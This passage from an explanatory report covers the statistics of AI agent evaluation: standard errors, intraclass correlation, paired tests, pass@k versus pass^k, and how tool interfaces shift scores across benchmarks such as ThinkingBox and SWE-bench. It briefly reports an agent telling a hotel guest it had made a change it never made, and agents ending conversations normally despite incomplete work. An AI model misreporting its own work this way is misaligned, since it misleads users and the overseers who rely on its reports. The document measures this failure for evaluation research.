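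*PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, tested planning by giving an agent the shortest sufficient sequence of tools before it started. The agent with this plan outperformed both the same agent without it and a team of several agents, so choosing the sequence was a substantial part of the difficulty. It still became less efficient as the tasks grew more complex, which suggests that carrying out the steps was a separate problem.

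A repair can also confirm a diagnosis in a deployed agent. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a method that traces errors back through a run's dependency graph. The method linked 23% of one agent's failures to a single bug that truncated the policy text the agent retrieved. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points.

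## How uncertain is a score, and when do two scores differ?

An agent's score usually changes when the same benchmark is run again, because the agent does not act the same way each time. The score would also change if the benchmark had different tasks of the same kind. A standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, can account for only the first source of variation or for both. This choice can determine whether one agent appears better than another.

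Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of uncertainty. Each model's score is an average over these 10,140 runs. The tasks are based on confidential support cases, with invented companies, customers and records. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the task's database. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user, who opens with a fixed request and then sends at most ten more messages, giving further facts only when the agent asks for them. A program then checks whether the database matches the one final state that the task allows. In 30 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also checks the agent's last message. A run that ends in a technical error counts as a failure.

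### Variation between tasks and between runs

Suppose an agent passes task i with probability ρᵢ. If it attempts the task N times independently, its observed pass rate has mean ρᵢ and variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N. The probabilities also differ from task to task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger population, in which the ρᵢ have mean μ and variance τ².

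The observed pass rate on a task can therefore differ from μ for two reasons: the task is easier or harder than average for this agent, or the agent was lucky or unlucky. Luck averages out to zero on every task, so it is uncorrelated with difficulty and the two variances add up. If w is the average of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), the observed pass rate on a randomly drawn task has variance τ² + w/N. The score is the average over M independent tasks, which divides the variance by M:

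Var(score) = (τ² + w/N) / M

The standard error is the square root. More tasks reduce both parts of the variance, while more runs per task reduce only the second.

Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on ThinkingBox with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points. Squaring 0.0191 and multiplying by 507 gives τ² + w/20 = 0.185. With one run per task, each result is a pass or fail with an average of 0.665, so its variance is τ² + w = 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.223. Solving the two equations gives w ≈ 0.040 and τ² ≈ 0.183.

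With one run per task, the standard error would have been √(0.223/507), or 2.10 points. The other 9,633 runs lowered it by only 0.19 points, and even unlimited runs would not lower it below 1.90 points. Repeated runs lowered Kimi-K3's standard error more, from 2.20 to 1.55 points.

Repeating runs helped less for Opus 5 than for Kimi-K3 because Opus 5 usually either can or cannot do a task. It had the same result in all 20 runs on 347 of the 507 tasks (241 passes and 106 failures), so the first run provided most of the information available from all 20. Kimi-K3 had the same result every time on only 99 tasks. On the rest, the result of a single run depended partly on luck, and averaging over repeated runs reduced that effect.

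The table shows the same calculation for the seven highest-scoring models that Li and colleagues did not train. The last column leaves out τ², so it gives the error for these 507 tasks alone.

| Model | Pass rate | Standard error, new tasks, 20 runs | Standard error, new tasks, 1 run | Standard error, same tasks, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 1.91 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 1.63 | 2.11 | 0.31 |
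| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 1.66 | 2.16 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 1.69 | 2.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 2.03 | 2.19 | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 0.36 |

A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave 2.5 points. The same mistake would shrink the standard error for Opus 5 from 1.91 to 0.47.

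The bootstrap avoids this mistake and needs no formula for the variance. Li and colleagues drew 507 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and kept all 20 runs of each task they drew. They calculated the average, repeated the procedure many times, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. For Opus 5 this range is 62.8% to 70.2%, almost the same as 66.50% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

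### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + w)

The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a one-run score's variance that comes from differences between tasks, is about 0.82 for Opus 5 and 0.47 for Kimi-K3. Running every task N times multiplies the variance of a one-run score by ICC + (1 − ICC)/N, so a small pilot study that estimates the ICC can show how much repetition would help.

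*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) measured the ICC on GAIA with 64 runs per question. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and had an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629.

A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the ICC does not rise, contrary to what Mustahsan and colleagues argue. They treat a high ICC as a sign of a consistent agent, but the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has an ICC of zero because its tasks do not differ in difficulty, whereas an agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half has an ICC of 1.

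Their own results show that ICC also depends on how much scores differ between questions. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require information from several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. GPT-5 did vary somewhat more between runs (the average within-task variance, w, was about 0.089, against 0.063). But most of the gap in ICC came from the variance between questions, which was 0.088 for GPT-5 and 0.174 for GPT-4o. This makes w a more direct measure of inconsistency.

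Mustahsan and colleagues' general formula for the standard error also counts repeated runs as separate tasks. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, it would give a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points, but the interval in their results is about ±8.5 points, which is consistent with a sample of 50 questions.

### Is Claude Opus 5 better than GPT-5.4?

On ThinkingBox, Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.14 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.91² + 1.63²), or about 2.5 points. The lead is less than half that standard error, so it is weak evidence that Opus 5 would do better on new tasks of this kind.

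For these 507 tasks alone, the standard error of the gap is √(0.20² + 0.31²), or about 0.4 points. The lead is about three times as large, so Opus 5 very probably has the higher true pass rate on ThinkingBox. Someone choosing a model for a different set of business tasks cannot rely on this ranking.

The results by domain show why the choice of tasks matters so much.

| Domain | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gap | Unpaired standard error of the gap |
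|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.7% | 76.3% | +4.4 | 5.1 |
| Car insurance | 65.8% | 62.7% | +3.2 | 5.6 |
| Hotel and travel booking | 50.0% | 68.1% | −18.2 | 5.6 |
| Bank IT support | 70.6% | 65.3% | +5.3 | 5.2 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 66.2% | 54.6% | +11.6 | 5.9 |

Without the booking tasks, Opus 5 would lead by 6.1 points. With twice as many of them, it would trail by 2.2.

Papers differ in which error they report. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, reports the error for new tasks and the error for repeated runs separately. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), the errors for differences in score cover only reruns of the same tasks, while the errors for costs also cover variation between tasks. A reader who compared the two directly could easily conclude that the scores were more precise than the costs.

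### Comparing agents task by task

The error of 2.5 points ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. If a sample happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the difference on each task first. If r is the correlation between the two agents' pass rates across tasks, the standard error of the gap satisfies

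SE(gap)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

For Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to 1.8 points. The correlation would have to be about 0.96 before a lead of 1.14 points exceeded 1.96 standard errors. A correlation that high is unlikely because the models differ so much on booking and consulting tasks.

Pairing can change the conclusion even with only one run per task. Suppose agent A passes 75 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 65. The table shows two ways this could happen.

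| Result | Agents pass similar tasks | Agents pass different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 63 | 50 |
| Only A passes | 12 | 25 |
| Only B passes | 2 | 15 |
| Both fail | 23 | 10 |

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. It subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides by the total number of these tasks. If the agents were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The first case gives 9²/14 = 5.8 and the second gives 9²/40 = 2.0. The ten-point gap is statistically significant in the first case, where the agents pass similar tasks, but not in the second. With an unpaired test, it would not be significant in either case.

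Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on separate training tasks. Its pass rate on the 98 retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. An unpaired comparison gives this 3.9-point gain a standard error of 5.9 points, so it could easily be chance. Task by task, however, the model improved on 45 tasks, got worse on 16 and stayed the same on 37. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials.

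That calculation is a sign test. It uses only the direction of each change, so its result would stay the same even if a few large declines cancelled out many small improvements. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses a permutation test, which also accounts for the size of the changes. The test randomly flips the sign of each task's difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one.

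Milletarì and Kundu report a standard error of just 0.8 points for the retail gain. Recalculating it from their pass rates shows that it includes only the variation between runs, so it applies only to these 98 tasks. A standard error for new retail tasks would also have to include how much the gain varies from task to task.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

An agent's score can vary widely between runs even when the set-up stays the same. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and grader. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

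The standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better summary than the range of 18.9 points, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the expected gap between the best and the worst is about 6 points for two runs, 17 for ten and 21 for 23. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so two agents tested once each would have to score about 15 points apart for their difference to be distinguishable from noise. A developer who reported only the best of the 23 runs would overstate the average by 7.4 points.

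With 95 tasks, some variation in the score between runs is unavoidable. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation is at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or about 4.7 points, and it is that high only if every task has the same chance of success. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly higher, which could be chance, because 23 runs give only a rough estimate. But tasks normally differ in difficulty, which lowers the expected standard deviation. With an ICC of 0.5, it would be 3.3 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for 5.4. In that case, something probably affected many tasks in the same run, such as a slow server or an unannounced change to a model.

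The variation also combines noise from the agent, which acts differently each time, and from the grader, whose generated criteria and verdicts can change. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that their reruns cannot separate the two, because they never graded the same trajectory more than once.

Suppose an agent does a task properly in 80% of runs, and the grader passes 90% of proper runs and 20% of the others. The overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and the variance of a single verdict is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. The agent's inconsistency contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.078. The remaining 0.104 comes from the grader, which sometimes gives different verdicts on the same trajectory. Grading each trajectory several times and averaging the verdicts would reduce only the grader's part, and it would not correct verdicts that are consistently wrong.

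ThinkingBox has little grading noise because a program alone grades 477 of its tasks. The simulated user still adds variation across the benchmark's 20 runs.

### How many runs are enough?

The most detailed data on repeated runs come from coding. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They paired each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

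Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The model then always picks the most probable next token, but rounding and the way a server groups requests can change the probabilities slightly, and one different token affects everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and eventually inserted its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

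Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each agent a comparison needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With LiveMCPBench's σ of 5.4 points, detecting a difference of 2 points would require about 115 full benchmark runs per agent.

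On a single task, variation between runs can be even larger relative to the differences of interest. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on a continuous scale. They ran each of six harness-model combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. When they compared combinations using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the harnesses reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

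These calculations treat the tasks as fixed. Thirty-six runs could show that one agent is a point better on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is better at software problems in general. If the result is meant to generalize to new tasks, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For two models like Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, this is about 5 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their scores across tasks. Detecting a 2-point difference would require about 3,200 tasks.

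When the total number of runs is limited, spreading them over more tasks gives a smaller standard error than repeating fewer tasks more often. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within a task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Repetition becomes worthwhile once there are no more tasks to add, or when the aim is to measure consistency on the same task.

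The same limits apply to comparisons between short and long chains. Detecting a fall in pass rate from 50% to 40% takes about 380 tasks at each length if each task is run once and the short and long tasks are unrelated. With 50 tasks at each depth, FuncBenchGen can detect differences of about 28 points or more, and GPT-5's drop between depths 2 and 5 is much larger than that. Running each long task both in full and with some of its calls already done would allow a paired comparison, which could considerably reduce the number of tasks needed.

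### When tasks are related

The standard errors for new tasks all assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks built from the same template or database often are not, since an agent that misunderstands one may misunderstand the others. If tasks come in families of m tasks each, and pass rates within a family have correlation c, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. For 100 tasks in 20 families of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The benchmark is then about as informative as 33 independent tasks, and the standard error is 1.7 times what it would be if all 100 tasks were independent.

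*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act and when they should hold back, handles this by resampling whole families of tasks. It also divides the same families into different groups many times, but does not treat the variation between these divisions as evidence about new families, because regrouping a fixed set of families gives no information about families outside it.

Li and colleagues built the ThinkingBox tasks from templates for recurring kinds of request. Their bootstrap resamples individual tasks, so the published standard errors are probably too small if several tasks share a template. They also do not claim that the 507 tasks are a random or representative sample of business work, and the bootstrap cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample.

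Scores also vary between domains, so an estimate for a new business domain has to treat the five existing ones as the sample. Opus 5's domain scores range from 50.0% to 80.7%, which gives their average a standard error of about 5 points instead of 1.91. The standard error of its lead over GPT-5.4 also rises to about 5 points. Both figures are rough because five domains are too few to estimate the variation well.

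### Small groups and many comparisons

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors fails for small groups and for scores near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes a task in all 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, although its true pass rate could easily be 95%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including the true pass rates that would make the observed result reasonably likely. It extends from 84% to 100% for 20 passes in 20 runs, and from 24% to 76% for five passes among ToolHop's ten six-call tasks.

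Li and colleagues used Wilson intervals when they checked ThinkingBox's simulated user. Two language models judged whether the task and conversation supported the user's claims in 19,390 messages, and labeled 6.3% of the messages "unsupported". One human reviewer checked a sample of these labels and confirmed all 60 "supported" labels (interval 94% to 100%) but only 32 of 60 "unsupported" labels (41% to 65%), so the true rate of invented claims is uncertain. The labeling models also marked 10.4% of the user's messages to GPT-5.4 as unsupported, compared with 1.7% of those to Opus 5. This suggests that the simulated user treated the two agents differently, which may have affected the comparison between them.

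With very few tasks, a 95% interval has to extend more than 1.96 standard errors in each direction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks with three runs each. Averaging the repeated runs leaves five paired differences, not 15. A standard error estimated from five differences is imprecise, so the interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors in each direction.

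Benchmarks that make many comparisons have the opposite problem, because some differences will probably look significant by chance. ThinkingBox's 18 models form 153 pairs. If all the models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect seven or eight pairs to show a "significant" difference. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks, used a paired bootstrap to compare all 55 pairs of its eleven agent configurations, and found that the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 45 pairs. If there were no real differences, we would expect fewer than three, so most of the 45 differences are probably real, but those whose intervals only narrowly excluded zero may not be.

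Holm's method, which *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses, limits the chance of making even one false claim. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a gap at least as large if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. In the domain comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4's advantage in booking has a p-value of about 0.001, which is below the first threshold of 0.01, so it remains significant. Opus 5's apparent advantage in consulting has a p-value of 0.049, which would be significant on its own but is far above the second threshold of 0.0125.

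## What do repeated attempts at the same task show?

Repeating a benchmark makes its average score more precise and shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose agent A completes the same half of the tasks on every attempt and never completes the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of completing each task. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but only A's failures can be predicted from earlier attempts.

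Two measures separate these agents. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes task i with probability ρᵢ and the attempts are independent, all k succeed with probability ρᵢᵏ and all k fail with probability (1 − ρᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over M tasks gives:

pass^k = (1/M) × Σ ρᵢᵏ

pass@k = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − ρᵢ)ᵏ]

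When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

| Agent | Pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always passes half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B: even chance on every task | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

Suppose agent A always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt. The chance of completing the same task on all four attempts, called pass^4, is ½ × 1⁴ + ½ × 0⁴, or 50%, for agent A and 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, for agent B. Raising A's average success rate to the fourth power would also give 6.25%, but that is the chance of completing four different tasks drawn at random, which is the same for both agents. Agent A's advantage is that its users can learn which tasks it handles and give the others to someone else.

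### Which measure fits which use?

pass@k suits work where someone can check each attempt and try again. A programmer, for instance, can test an agent's code and keep the first version that passes. The check has to be reliable, however. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 10% of incorrect ones. If the agent can never do the task, 20 attempts still have an 88% chance of producing a wrong result that the check accepts.

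An agent's own report is a poor check on whether it finished the task. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking has not changed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed ThinkingBox runs by 12 models. In 80.9% of those runs, the agent had made at least one call to a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally.

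For a retry to work, the failed attempt must also leave no changes behind. ThinkingBox restores its database between runs, but a real shop cannot do this after every mistake. In the keyboard run from τ-bench, retrying on the same order would not have helped, because the order could not be exchanged again after the first exchange.

pass^k suits work that recurs and that nobody checks before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases and denies it in the other two. Retrying would hide this inconsistency, while pass^5 would count the task as a failure.

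### Twenty attempts at each ThinkingBox task

On ThinkingBox's business tasks, Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.50% on single attempts to 47.53% at pass^20, and Kimi-K3 falls from 57.37% to 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B passes 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but has a pass^20 of 10.93%. The table also shows how many of the 507 tasks each model passed every time and how many it failed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Passed all 20 | Failed all 20 |
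|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

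GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of the contrast between agents A and B. Their pass rates differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on more than three times as many tasks, while Kimi-K3 passed at least one attempt on 116 more tasks. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice when results can be checked reliably and retrying takes little time or money, and GPT-6 Astra would be better for recurring unsupervised work.

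One retry can change how two models compare. Let ρ be a model's chance of solving a given task in one attempt, and let w be the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over the tasks. Since ρ² = ρ − ρ(1 − ρ), the chance that both of two attempts succeed (pass^2) is the pass rate minus w, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@2) is the pass rate plus w. The published standard errors imply a w of about 4 points for Opus 5 and 13 points for Kimi-K3. Opus 5 leads by 9 points on single attempts, but with two attempts both models would succeed at least once on about 70% of tasks. The chance that both attempts succeed would be about 63% for Opus 5 and 44% for Kimi-K3.

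### Two ways to estimate pass^k

Researchers can't observe an agent's true success probability on a task, so they estimate pass^k from c successes in N runs. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 19 successes in 20 runs, 3,876 of the 4,845 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.8. The only possible group of 20 contains every run, so the estimate of pass^20 is 1 if the agent passed every time and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate over the benchmark is the share of tasks that the agent passed all 20 times.

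Li and colleagues say they instead average (c/20)²⁰, known as the plug-in estimate, which counts a task with 19 successes as 0.36, not 0. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Grok-4.3, for example, passed no task all 20 times, but its plug-in score is 0.72%.

The plug-in estimate is too high on average. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, the curve of pᵏ bends upward, so a lucky result raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages about 26%. The bias is much smaller when k is well below the number of runs. For the same task, the true pass^5 is 59% and the plug-in estimate averages about 62%.

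Microsoft reports a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4, which is the share of tasks it passed every time, while the later paper reports 30.62%. Both report 128 tasks that it always passed and 45 that it always failed, so the 5.37-point difference comes from the estimator, not from a change in the agent.

The figure for Opus 5 appears to be the unbiased estimate, although the paper labels the whole column as plug-in. It equals 241/507 exactly, and a plug-in estimate would be higher because Opus 5 also passed 160 tasks between 1 and 19 times, about 12 times on average. Its 47.5% is therefore best compared with the unbiased estimates of 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. The pass@20 scores need no correction because they are the shares of tasks that each model passed at least once.

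Bjarnason and colleagues used the unbiased estimates in their coding experiments. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on single attempts, 52.9% at pass@5 and 15.5% at pass^5. Devstral-2, which ran in a different harness, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. They conclude that stronger models solve tasks more consistently. ThinkingBox shows that this does not always hold, since GPT-5.4 has a higher pass rate than GPT-6 Astra but is much less consistent.

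### What did training change?

Comparing pass@k with pass^k can also show whether a change helped a model solve more tasks or solve the same tasks more consistently. The reinforcement learning that improved Qwen3.8-27B's retail score also raised its overall pass rate, from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the difference between the original and trained models was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20, while the estimates of pass^k rose. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

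The choice of training tasks may explain this pattern. Li and colleagues estimated how often the base model would pass each candidate task and left out those it would almost never pass, so the model got little training on the hardest tasks. pass@20 also started at 89%, which left little room for improvement. The result does not rule out that reinforcement learning can help a model solve new tasks.

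### What can pass^k miss?

The formulas assume that attempts fail independently. Suppose a tool is down on 10% of days, and the agent fails every run on those days and passes every run on the others. Each run then has a 90% chance of success. For four attempts on a random day, the formulas give a pass^4 of 66% and a pass@4 of 99.99%, but both are actually 90%, because the four attempts succeed or fail together. When failures share a cause, retries help less than the pass@k formula implies. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work.

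Occasional faults outside the model lower pass^k more than they lower the single-attempt score. ThinkingBox counts random technical errors as failures. If such errors ended 1% of runs, an otherwise perfect agent would score 99% on single attempts but 82% on pass^20, which requires all 20 attempts to succeed.

The simulated user's replies also differ between runs, so Li and colleagues describe their results as measuring robustness to a range of conversations, not repetition of one fixed dialogue. This makes the test more realistic, because real customers also vary, but some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user rather than the agent.

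An agent that succeeds in all 20 of 20 runs could still have a true success rate of 95%, so a company that handles the same request thousands of times a month needs evidence about failures too rare to show up in 20 runs.

Pass^k counts all failures equally, so leaving a support ticket open counts the same as canceling the wrong customer's booking. Among the 79,853 failed runs, 25.4% lacked a required change and 43.3% contained an extra, unintended one (some runs had both). These percentages don't measure how much harm the mistakes would have caused.

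### Reliability beyond repeated success

Rabanser and colleagues argue for a broader account of reliability, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether outcomes, actions and costs stay similar | five runs of each task |
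| Robustness | whether the agent copes with changed conditions | tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its success | the agent rates its confidence after finishing |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | a language model reviews each run |

Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With unlimited runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0. With only five runs, B would score about 0.2, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so an agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1.

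The safety score accounts for some failures being worse than others. It multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of runs scores 0.975, while one with high-severity violations in 2% of runs scores 0.98. Many companies would prefer the first agent despite its lower score, so the choice of weights matters a lot to the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

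### Has reliability improved as fast as average success?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had verified. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period. It rose moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA.

Newer models estimated their own success rates better and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their outcomes became only slightly more consistent across attempts, and they became no better on GAIA at telling which of their answers were correct. Most models handled injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

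The way Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability may account for some of the gap. Most models already scored close to the maximum on handling faults and changed formats, so those scores could hardly rise. A weak model can also look consistent because it fails nearly every task, and its consistency score can fall as it improves to passing half of them. This might help explain why small models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task. They used only one harness per benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are too few to distinguish models with similar scores.

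Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. A straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

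They also consider whether reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. The required level depends on the use, since a person who reviews an agent's work can catch its mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

ThinkingBox's results for newer models are more encouraging about consistency. Counting only the tasks that a model passed at least once avoids giving credit for consistent failure. Of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 25% every time and Claude Opus 5 passed 60%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 28% and GPT-6 Astra passed 64%. Opus 5 also has a far higher pass rate than Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass rate than GPT-5.4 and fails every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3,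 another 2026 model, passed every time on only 14% of the tasks it passed at least once, so newer models are not always more consistent.

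## How much of a score comes from the set-up rather than the model?

Leaderboards list pass rates by model, but a pass rate also depends on the tools, the harness and often the simulated user the model talks to. Changing any one of these can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

### The same kind of data behind 9, 26 or 116 tools

Naik and colleagues built three interfaces to VAKRA's databases. One has 9 general tools for operations such as filtering and aggregating, which the agent has to combine. Another has 26 narrower tools with fewer arguments each. The third has about 116 ready-made endpoints per question, and a single call to the right one performs most of the steps needed to answer it. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly.

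| | 9 general tools | 26 narrower tools | About 116 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.0 | 38.6 | 60.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 49.5 |
| Granite 4 Small | 26.1 | 28.1 | 50.0 |
| Number of questions | 1,397 | 549 | 1,597 |
| Average calls per question | 3.89 | 4.11 | 1.00 |

All five models did best with the endpoints, but some gained much more than others. Granite beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points with the endpoints and trailed it by 13.2 points with the general tools. With this many questions, the standard error of that 15.7-point swing is only about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

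The interface also affected where models went wrong. With the 26 narrower tools, GPT-5.5 chose the right tools for 60.7% of questions and had the right arguments as well for 58.8%, so nearly all its tool-call errors came from choosing the wrong tools. Having only 9 general tools made the choice easier but the arguments harder to get right. GPT-5.5 then chose the right tools for 86.6% of questions, but had the right arguments as well for only 64.1%.

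The table cannot show how much of the difference is due to the interface, because Naik and colleagues used different questions, from a different mix of domains, for each interface. The interface explains some of the extra calls, since an endpoint bundles several operations, but the questions may also be harder. A cleaner test would give the same models the same questions through all three interfaces.

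### Calling tools through code

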